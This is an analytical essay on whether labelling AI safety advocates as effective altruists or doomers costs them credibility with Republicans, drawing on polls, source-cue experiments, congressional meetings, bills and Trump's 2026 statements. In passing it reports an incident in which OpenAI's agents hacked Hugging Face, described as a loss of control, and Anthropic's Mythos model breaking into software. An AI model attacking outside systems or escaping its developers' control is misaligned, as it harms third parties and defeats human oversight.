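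Early screening of this kind is plausible in the Trump administration. *New Federal Hires* (Ruch, 2026) argues that the administration's main concern about new federal employees is whether they fit the president's priorities. Ruch writes for Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group that opposes many of those priorities, and his complaint is about federal hiring in general. But officials who wanted to screen out effective altruists would find it easy. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, Giving What We Can publishes the names of many people who have taken its pledge, and the movement's main forum is public and searchable.

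Some people would also exclude themselves. A researcher who saw what happened to Burns might not apply to CAISI. Another might apply but leave an Open Philanthropy fellowship off her résumé. If she got the job, her affiliation would have done her a small harm, but she would have lost nothing that a journalist could report.

A shortage of effective altruists in the Trump administration would not prove that anyone had kept them out. Most of them are on the left, and many would not want to work for Trump. AI companies pay far more than the government, and a testing body with $10 million a year has few jobs to offer. Successful candidates are also easy to miss. If an agency hired a former Open Philanthropy grantee and was happy with the work, the appointment would probably never make the news.

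Better evidence would have to include the people who were turned down. Congress could ask agencies for their shortlists and the reasons they gave for rejecting candidates. Journalists could request some of the same records, as the Washington Examiner did with records of Ben Buchanan's salary. Horizon could publish how many offices in each party interviewed its fellows and how many made offers. Researchers could also apply for internships in congressional offices with pairs of invented résumés that differ only in whether they list a fellowship linked to effective altruism, a method often used to study discrimination. They couldn't safely do the same with federal agencies, because lying on an application for a federal job can be a crime.

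## Whether labels change whom people believe

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether calling an AI expert an "effective altruist" or a "doomer" makes people trust that expert less. The simplest such experiment would show everyone the same warning from the same expert, tell a randomly chosen half that she is an effective altruist, and compare how many people in each half believed her. Political scientists call this kind of detail a source cue: information about who is speaking that changes how people judge the message. They have tested source cues on many other subjects, and a few recent experiments involve AI. Field randomly gave AI experts different texts, but he didn't label anyone.

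### How many Americans know of effective altruism

A label can hurt a speaker only if listeners already dislike what it stands for, or if somebody tells them to. Few Americans know effective altruism well enough to dislike it. The polling company YouGov reported in 2023 that 22% were familiar with it, a figure that Moss (2023), in *Are 1-in-5 Americans familiar with EA?*, considered very unlikely. In his own organisation's survey of 6,130 people, 19% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% passed checks on whether they had.

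That organisation, Rethink Priorities, does research for charities and donors, many of them connected to the movement. It surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. While 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. After asking people to explain effective altruism, the researchers estimated that only 1% to 2% of adults could describe it even loosely. By comparison, 20% said they had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, and 4% had heard of Open Philanthropy.

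Of the few who knew the movement, 65% to 70% viewed it favourably and 20% to 28% unfavourably. About seven months earlier, the survey's first wave, *Pulse 2024*, found that 51% of people who clearly understood the term viewed the movement favourably and 38% unfavourably. The improvement may be due to chance, because so few respondents knew the movement (less than 1% of 5,600, or at most 56 people). In the 2025 survey, people who had also heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. FTX may have damaged the movement's reputation, but people who had heard of FTX may also follow the news more closely and could have had other reasons to think less of the movement.

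Rethink Priorities also showed a short, friendly description of effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. Half of Republicans liked the idea and 10% disliked it, compared with 67% and 4% of Democrats. Opinion had become slightly less favorable since 2024, most of all among Republicans, older people and those with less education. The description mentioned AI only as one example of a long-term risk. It left out FTX, the donors' support for Democrats and any wish to slow technology down, so these results can't show how Republicans would react to the movement as its critics describe it.

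All of this evidence predates the September 2026 campaign by more than a year. Republican voters who first heard of effective altruism from the Pentagon's posts were told it was the opposite of Americanism, which is very different from how the survey described it. "Doomer" doesn't need to be explained, since people can tell it is an insult without knowing anything about AI.

#### Tests of the name itself

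In a separate experiment, Rethink Priorities divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups. One saw only names such as "effective altruism" and "existential risk reduction", another saw only descriptions of the same ideas, and the third saw both. People generally liked the names less than the descriptions, mainly because more people were neutral about a name they didn't understand. "Longtermism" did badly in every form, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well. In a British sample of about 1,200, effective altruism was only slightly less popular than AI safety.

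Before the results came out, forecasters on a prediction market bet on six of the comparisons and got four wrong, which is a good reason to be wary of anyone who feels sure how the public will react to a label. In later experiments reported in *Framing EA*, Moss (2025) found that changing the noun used for effective altruism made only a small difference.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $88,240 to Rethink Priorities for branding experiments of this kind, which test how the public responds to the movement's names. But people in these tests rated ideas and phrases, not advocates. They might be indifferent to effective altruism in a list of causes and still distrust an effective altruist who wanted to regulate AI.

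### Experiments on who is speaking

The closest available experiment tested trust in a chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation.

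Among the quarter of participants who saw no warning beforehand, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Another quarter first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). A milder warning, without the photograph, reduced it by 23%.

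Both warnings had a larger negative effect than a general statement that chatbots can be biased, so the mention of the other party seems to have mattered. The researchers found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned the mistaken belief altogether, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

People who had read that warning stayed engaged, writing and arguing more than the others, and ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its influence. If people respond to experts the same way, an expert with an unpopular affiliation would face more pushback but could still persuade some of them.

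A more neutral label had no clear effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Arguments labeled as AI-written raised it by about one point less than those labeled as human-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of three points, so they could have missed a smaller one.

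The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that a label does more harm when it tells people the source is on the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about ChatGPT did this, while Gallegos and colleagues told people only what kind of author they were reading. To most Americans, the words "effective altruist" alone would probably be closer to a neutral label. A Republican who hears that effective altruists helped write Biden's executive order and want to hold America back has heard something more like the warning about ChatGPT.

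#### Party leaders and candidates

Trump's own statements may move Republicans more than any label for his opponents. In an experiment published in 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand gave 4,531 American partisans arguments about 24 policy issues. They told some participants that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people knew their leader disagreed. If the same is true of AI, Trump's calling the danger a "hoax" would make Republicans less worried but still open to new evidence.

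Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested party cues in AI policy. They wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws. They asked almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in five Republican states and Michigan, whether a candidate's position on AI would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate, and randomly varied the candidate's party and position. Trump voters strongly favoured Republican candidates who wanted to hold AI companies liable for harm to children. People are poor judges of what would change their vote, but the result suggests that a Republican can support regulating AI companies without seeming disloyal, at least when the issue is child safety.

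Toscano and Stone also asked people to judge statements by well-known figures without naming the speakers. About 44% agreed with Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man", 35% agreed with David Sacks about cutting red tape, and 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. No group saw the names, so the results don't show how much the names would have changed the answers. Showing them to half the sample would have tested this.

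### Scientists who take sides

AI safety researchers often campaign for the policies they think their findings support. Climate scientists do the same, and psychologists and political scientists have tested whether advocacy reduces scientists' credibility. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,235 Americans each read a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. Participants found him about as credible when he called for limits on carbon emissions from coal plants as when he only reported a finding. They found him less credible only when he called for more nuclear power stations. They seem to have objected more to the particular policy than to a scientist advocating one.

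Open support for a party damages a source's credibility more. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, and Floyd Zhang later surveyed roughly 4,000 Americans and told a random subset about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted Nature much less, and fewer of them asked to see its articles on Covid vaccines. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

Alabrese, Capozza and Garg found a similar penalty for individuals. Members of the public and a group of journalists saw invented profiles of academics who had posted about politics. Politically neutral academics were the most credible. The stronger the posts, the less people believed the academic, especially if their own views were the opposite.

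These results fit the explanation that AI safety advocates lost Republicans by associating with Democrats. They suggest that an advocate who works for a Democratic president risks losing more credibility with Republican listeners than one who asks Congress to require safety tests. But Kotcher, Zhang and the others studied affiliations that nearly every American understands. Most people would have to learn that effective altruists lean left before they could react to effective altruism as a partisan cue.

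AI researchers may also have had less partisan reputations already. In a June 2025 paper described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Dror Walter and colleagues found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, but that views of AI scientists were less politically divided. That made it easier for politicians to turn AI scientists into partisan figures, and the Trump administration's attacks on Anthropic came after the paper appeared.

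### Tests of messages about AI risk

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

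After more details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of that incident for the August round. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and people stopped treating future dangers as scaremongering.

The firm gave no number of participants and no scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. The executives were also unusual messengers, since conservatives may have doubted them because they sell AI, not because of any link to effective altruism. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little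 or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

An older test, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, also found that appeals to authority work badly. The argument from expert opinion did less than any other to raise people's estimates of the danger. If that is generally true, labels may do less harm than advocates fear. Listeners who distrust an advocate are unlikely to take her word for a claim, but they can still check her account of what happened at Hugging Face.

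Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) varied the subject of the message rather than the speaker. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, so he was interested in what makes people act, and someone can believe a warning about extinction without acting on it.

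Three larger experiments, with a total of 10,800 participants, compared headlines about catastrophe with headlines about AI's immediate harms and its benefits. Neuroscience News reported that people were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. Reading about catastrophe made them more worried about it but no less worried about the immediate harms. This counts against the complaint AI researchers made to Politico in 2023 that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. However, the experiments measured the public's attention, not that of Congress.

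### The polls of September 2026

Several organisations polled Americans about AI around the time of the campaign against effective altruism, and Politico's poll is the best known. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Public First, a London company (not the American political network of the same name), surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These three groups made up 63% of all respondents, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters.

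About half of those surveyed thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. More people preferred pausing development (48%) than continuing it (31%). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing.

Later polls found similar levels of concern. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed building superintelligent AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

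The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. It was ten points when Politico asked about AI destroying humanity, but 24 points when YouGov asked whether AI's risks were "very serious" (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

| Question | Poll | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
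| Development should pause | Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov, September 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov, 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
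| Concerned that some technology will end humanity | YouGov, before September 2026 | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |

#### What the polls can't show about the attacks

The polls do not show that the attacks failed or backfired, even though most Trump voters still saw a serious risk.

The most obvious problem with Politico's poll is its timing. Interviewing began the day after Amodei published his essay, and Trump called the warnings a conspiracy on 14 September, the second of the three days of interviewing. Some people had therefore answered before he wrote this, and many of the rest had probably not seen it. The Pentagon's caption about never becoming "an effective altruist country" appeared the day after interviewing ended.

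The attacks also came amid other alarming news, including Jacob Coxon's resignation, the executives' call for a slowdown and the hacking of Hugging Face. Politico's result of 60% therefore can't show whether the attacks worked. For example, they would have lowered the figure if the news alone would have led 70% of Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk, but raised it if the news alone would have led only 50% to do so.

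YouGov's comparison with 2023 covers a longer period but has the same weakness. Concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one among conservatives. Republican attacks may have kept conservatives from growing more worried as events became more alarming, or liberals may have grown more worried because Trump and his allies were now in charge of AI policy. Two measurements three years apart can't show when the groups diverged, and the earlier question about technology in general suggests that a party gap existed before September. Quinnipiac came closest to a short before-and-after comparison, but its question was about daily life rather than extinction. It found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives, little changed since March.

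None of these results measures what voters think of the people giving the warnings. A voter can believe that AI might destroy humanity and also that effective altruists are dangerous fanatics. To measure the attacks' effect, a pollster would have needed to show Trump's posts to a random half of a sample and ask everyone whom they trusted. Questioning the same people before and after the campaign would also have helped, though other news that month would still have affected their answers.

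### Why congressional staff may react differently

Even a perfect experiment on voters might not show how labels affect Congress. Most voters have never heard of effective altruism, but an aide who handles technology for a Republican member has probably read about Horizon fellows, Cruz's letters or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The label could therefore have a large effect on staff and almost none on the public.

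Labels could have a smaller effect on congressional staff than on voters, who know much less about the people they hear named in the news. An aide may have worked with a memo's author for years and have plenty of better evidence about whether to trust her. Staff can also check a claim about chip exports with a committee lawyer or a rival think tank. An office with nobody else to ask about AI has a strong reason to overlook an awkward affiliation.

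An aide may also find a memo convincing but not pass it on, because a reporter or a primary opponent might find out who wrote it. In that case the affiliation reduces the author's influence without changing what anyone believes. Researchers running an experiment would need to ask staff separately whether they believed the memo and whether they would show it to their boss.

#### How many staff an experiment would need

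Suppose researchers send Republican staff the same two-page memo on testing AI models. Half the staff see only the author's name and qualifications, while the rest also learn that she is an effective altruist. Everyone then says whether they trust the memo's conclusions. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in trust between the groups (the study's power), and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none (the significance level).

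If p₁ is the share who trust the memo without the affiliation and p₂ the share who trust it with the affiliation, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the affiliation lowers trust from 50% to 35%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or about 167 people per group. If it lowers trust only to 45%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. Cutting the difference to a third multiplies the sample by about nine, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

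After the 2024 elections, Republicans held about 270 seats in Congress. If the technology aide from every one of those offices took part, each group would have about 135 people, too few to reliably detect even the 15-point fall. Busy aides seldom answer surveys, so 100 participants would be a good result. With 50 in each group, the study could reliably detect only a fall in trust from 50% to about 24% or lower.

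If the affiliation really lowered trust by 15 points, a study that small would find no significant difference about two times in three, and someone would probably misread that result as evidence that Republicans don't care about effective altruism. Any significant drop it did find would overstate the effect, because only an observed drop of about 19 points or more would count as significant.

Researchers could get more data from the same aides by asking each one to judge several memos, with the affiliation attached to some at random. They could also replace the yes-or-no question with a scale from 0 to 100, which picks up smaller changes in trust. But aides who see the words "effective altruist" several times may guess what the study is about and give the answer they think their boss would want.

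The same method could test each affiliation separately, even though real careers can combine several, as Collin Burns's may have. Some aides would read that the author was an effective altruist, others that she had worked for Anthropic, and others that she had served under Biden. But each added version needs its own group of readers, and the number of Republican aides who work on AI is limited.

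## Whether Republicans reject the warning or the people who give it

If Republicans object to the label "effective altruist" or "doomer", they should accept similar ideas from people who don't carry it. For example, they would turn down an effective altruist who wanted the government to test advanced models but listen to a China hawk or a populist senator who wanted the same thing. If they object to the warning itself, they should reject it no matter who gives it. Events since 2023 allow only a rough test, mainly because new speakers usually bring new reasons. A hawk who wants tests because of China is making a different argument from an effective altruist who warns of extinction, so his success can't show that the speaker alone made the difference.

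### Meetings with Republican staff

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between the pseudonymous writers Orpheus and hath, is the earliest detailed account. Orpheus, who was working with the Center for AI Safety in May and June 2023, emailed congressional technology staff and got about 50 to 70 meetings. Most of the staffers had no settled opinion and were glad to have someone explain what a large language model was, though Orpheus had half expected them to laugh at extinction as science fiction. A few already worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", a reference to the machine enemy in the Terminator films.

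Interest rarely turned into action. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing an AI bill or helping with someone else's. Orpheus counted only about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help pass a law. It found no trait, including political leaning, that predicted who would be sympathetic, but four people are far too few to show that the parties were equally receptive. Orpheus mentioned loss of control as only one of several dangers, so the staff were partly reacting to a milder message.

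The account is still a useful baseline, because Orpheus met these staffers before Politico wrote about the Horizon fellows and before Biden signed his executive order. At that time, few of them had a reason to hold ties to effective altruism against a visitor.

Judd Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, a software company that also researches alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2024 he and his colleagues pitched the subject to Republicans, including senior congressional staff and people from the House task force on AI. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published that November, describes the results. They started with technical basics, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a model. They wrote that their listeners repeatedly became alarmed and proposed remedies themselves, such as more money for the AI Safety Institute. They thought it helped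 that they came across as "authentically in-group", meaning real conservatives.

AE Studio had changed the message as well as the messenger, so this is not clear support for the idea that the messenger matters most. Its staff talked about China stealing American technology, compared safety research to the Manhattan Project, and said that none of this required slowing down. A Republican could like that pitch without agreeing to a pause or to licensing. Rosenblatt and his colleagues also acknowledged in a footnote that AE Studio did the kind of unconventional research it was urging the government to fund.

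Rosenblatt and his colleagues also saw signs that the parties were moving apart. They noted that five senators, none of them a Republican, had recently written to OpenAI about its safety procedures, and they suspected that senators from both parties would have signed such a letter six to eight months earlier.

Jason Green-Lowe's experience is a more direct test of the label, because his Center for AI Policy wanted federal licences for the most powerful models and Dean Ball had publicly counted it among the "doomers". Green-Lowe said that even in 2025 the Republican staff he met were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's official position. If he read them correctly, they were not judging either the warning or him.

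The administration answered in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan. The plan assigned CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, but also promised to remove "red tape". A staffer who followed the plan could support tests and research but would have had trouble supporting Green-Lowe's licences.

All of these people were advocates describing their own work. The best reason for caution came from Orpheus, who said that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and will not tell them they wasted everyone's time. Offices that agree to a meeting are also probably more interested than those that don't reply, and an advocate whose meetings go badly has little reason to write about them. The favours staffers did are better evidence of interest than their compliments. Some sent Orpheus work their offices were drafting,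 and a few arranged introductions to members of Congress, two in all. But nobody compared what these offices later did with the actions of similar offices that had no visit.

### The vote on state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws, the most lopsided Republican vote against the AI industry. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort after abandoning a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and made exceptions for child safety and musicians' voices. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected, largely because they wanted states to keep the power to protect their residents.

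The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Cruz, who had fought for it, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. Hardly any Republican senator gave catastrophic risk as a reason for removing it, although the ban would have blocked state laws on that subject too. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia came closer to doing so. She had voted for the House bill without knowing that the ban was in it. Afterwards she said, as an AI safety advocate could have, that it was dangerous to tie the states' hands for a decade when nobody knew what AI would be able to do by then.

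The vote shows that most Republicans would not give the industry everything it wanted. But they acted for the sake of children, artists and the states, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would have voted on a bill about losing control of AI.

### A bigger role for the AI Safety Institute

In May 2025 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They wanted the AI Safety Institute to do more. In the committee's summary (House China Committee, 2025), they praised the institute's "unique technical expertise" and asked about its need for resources.

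Biden had created this body, Elizabeth Kelly had run it before going to Anthropic, and Paul Christiano had led its work on safety. Moolenaar evidently didn't think those associations had ruined it. But every task he and Krishnamoorthi proposed concerned China: testing the best Chinese models, comparing them with American ones, helping companies prevent theft, and preparing for Chinese advances. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model had appeared that January, as a wake-up call. The summary contains nothing about an American model escaping its makers' control.

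Less than two weeks later, Lutnick removed "Safety" from the institute's name. He kept its testing work, and that autumn the renamed body published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models much like the ones Moolenaar had wanted. Republicans had accepted the institution and its methods for their own purpose.

### Representative Obernolte's bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, went further in 2026 with a bill to put CAISI into law, so that a later president could not simply abolish it. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), the bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, twice its budget. Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million. He had proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it because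 nobody yet knew what CAISI would need. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told him at a hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

The hearing took place the week OpenAI disclosed that its model had attacked Hugging Face. Obernolte called this a "loss of control at OpenAI" and said it showed how urgent CAISI's work was. AI safety researchers had used "loss of control" for years to describe what they feared most, and he used it without mentioning China or children. In 2023 he often told audiences that the danger of AI was not an army of evil robots with red laser eyes. He hadn't gone back on that, but he was now treating a system that acted against its makers' wishes as a practical problem. The change seems to have come from an actual incident rather than a new messenger.

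In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of his other bill, the Great American AI Act, which would place more requirements on the companies. It would mandate twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Three months later, Dario Amodei called for something close to mandatory audits of the largest developers.

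Obernolte and Trahan offered them as part of a bargain in which states would have to stop regulating AI development for three years. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* was more favourable. So a Republican had backed one of the safety advocates' main requests, and the first obstacle was the left's opposition to what he wanted in return.

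### Senator Hawley's bills

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by September 2026 members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Josh Hawley had sponsored several of the strictest, each with a Democrat. The ones he introduced in autumn 2025 cover several of the dangers people worry about.

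| Bill | Democratic partner | What it would do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Richard Blumenthal | Require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Loss of control, attacks by hostile states, harm to jobs and civil liberties |
| AI LEAD Act | Dick Durbin | Let people sue AI developers under product liability law | Injuries to users, especially children |
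| GUARD Act | Richard Blumenthal | Ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human | Sexual content and encouragement of self-harm |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Mark Warner | Make large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department | Unemployment |

Three of the four bills are about children, consumers or workers, subjects a populist could take up without any influence from effective altruists. In the fourth, the Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the testing programme should help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence. That is almost exactly the warning AI safety researchers first gave, in a bill led by a Republican. But when Hawley announced the bill, he spoke of national security, civil liberties and protections for workers. He apparently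 accepted the original argument but expected others to be more persuasive.

Blumenthal's office had hosted one of the fellows in Politico's 2023 articles, but Hawley still worked with Blumenthal on AI for years afterwards. Hawley is unusual, though, so his example is weak evidence of what a typical Republican senator would sign.

### Steve Bannon and the National Conservatism conference

Bannon, the broadcaster and former Trump strategist, has gone further than any of these legislators. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name came out, lists him among those who praised the book. Yudkowsky and his co-authors had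 an obvious interest in advertising his support, but his signature on the statement is public.

Bannon is the clearest exception to the idea that Republicans won't accept this warning from AI safety advocates. Journalists called Eliezer Yudkowsky a doomer more often than any other writer, and few people in the field make more radical demands. Bannon accepted both the danger Yudkowsky describes and his remedy, which most AI safety groups consider impractical. But Bannon has his own quarrel with the technology companies, and he doesn't have to pass a law or win an election.

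At the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, speakers gave about 1,200 attendees many reasons to fear AI. Hawley talked about unemployment. Others warned of censorship and of transhumanism, the wish to use technology to change human nature. A conservative psychology professor called for a worldwide shutdown of work on superintelligence. He began with the risk of extinction, citing AI safety experts' estimates, and remarked that many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" by it. He then spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion if everyone survived. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate.

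He also changed who the villains were. He described most American AI developers as "liberal Bay Area atheists" and grouped Rationalists, accelerationists and technology investors into one "cult" that wanted to build a god, although many Rationalists had spent years trying to prevent that. His audience could therefore accept much of the Rationalists' warning while continuing to despise them. He was pleased with the questions he got and the interest from conservative media, though this was his own assessment of how he did.

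### The White House after Mythos

In 2024, Biden's AI Safety Institute arranged to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The White House considered its own reviews in May 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at breaking into software. This would be a return to a practice that many Republicans associated with Biden.

In late May, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #170* that Trump had postponed the order indefinitely after David Sacks and others intervened, and thought that only the parts about protecting critical infrastructure would survive. Trump signed a version on 2 June. It set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models for evaluation, and did not require licences.

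The administration had accepted this warning from Anthropic, the AI company it distrusted most and the one most closely tied to effective altruism. Even Sacks thought the danger was real. The label evidently did not stop officials from believing a claim they could check for themselves. They could watch Mythos find weaknesses in software, and the National Security Agency was using it, but they had no way to check a forecast that some later model would take over the world.

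Officials were also selective about what they accepted. Transformer reported that in the same week Trump signed the order, Anthropic said the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI. Trump did not adopt the idea, and he attacked it when Amodei raised it again in September. Senior officials had reportedly discussed having the government take ownership stakes in the largest AI companies, which is much more intrusive than a safety test, so a general dislike of government interference cannot explain the choice.

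### What Trump said about "super intelligence"

That September, Trump often attacked the people giving the warnings. On the day he called the warnings a conspiracy, he also wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reported. In the same post, he boasted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and had stopped them from doing bad things. He evidently agreed that the companies might do harm, but thought he could restrain them without new rules. A week later, he dismissed talk of robots attacking humans by saying it came from "the same people" who had earlier predicted "We'll all be dead", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

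At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump promised to encourage AI rather than rein it in, and announced that American documents would now call it "super intelligence" (Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). In *Trump*, an article for the conservative site RedState, Clark (2026) emphasised the president's vow that "globalists" would never control it. A week after the announcement, Trump signed an order on the new name. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY".

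Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already popularised "superintelligence" as a term for an intellect that greatly surpasses human abilities in almost every area. AI safety researchers had used the word for what they feared, but Trump used it as a compliment, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon agreed that "artificial" wasn't very flattering. A Republican official who has used the word since then may mean an ordinary chatbot, so the word alone no longer shows that they take the warning seriously.

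Trump's statements about rules changed more than his vocabulary did, mostly in connection with China.

Before Xi Jinping's visit in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two leaders then agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In early November, after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump was again praising the "riches" that AI would bring (Porter, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, 2026).

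Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, that the United States and China would go on competing but had to reduce the risks of AI together. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans for a dialogue in which they would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious AI incidents, both of which AI safety groups have asked for.

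Two months before meeting Xi in November, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ. On 19 November he told the leaders gathered in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) also quotes him as saying of the technology, "It may be too super", and notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

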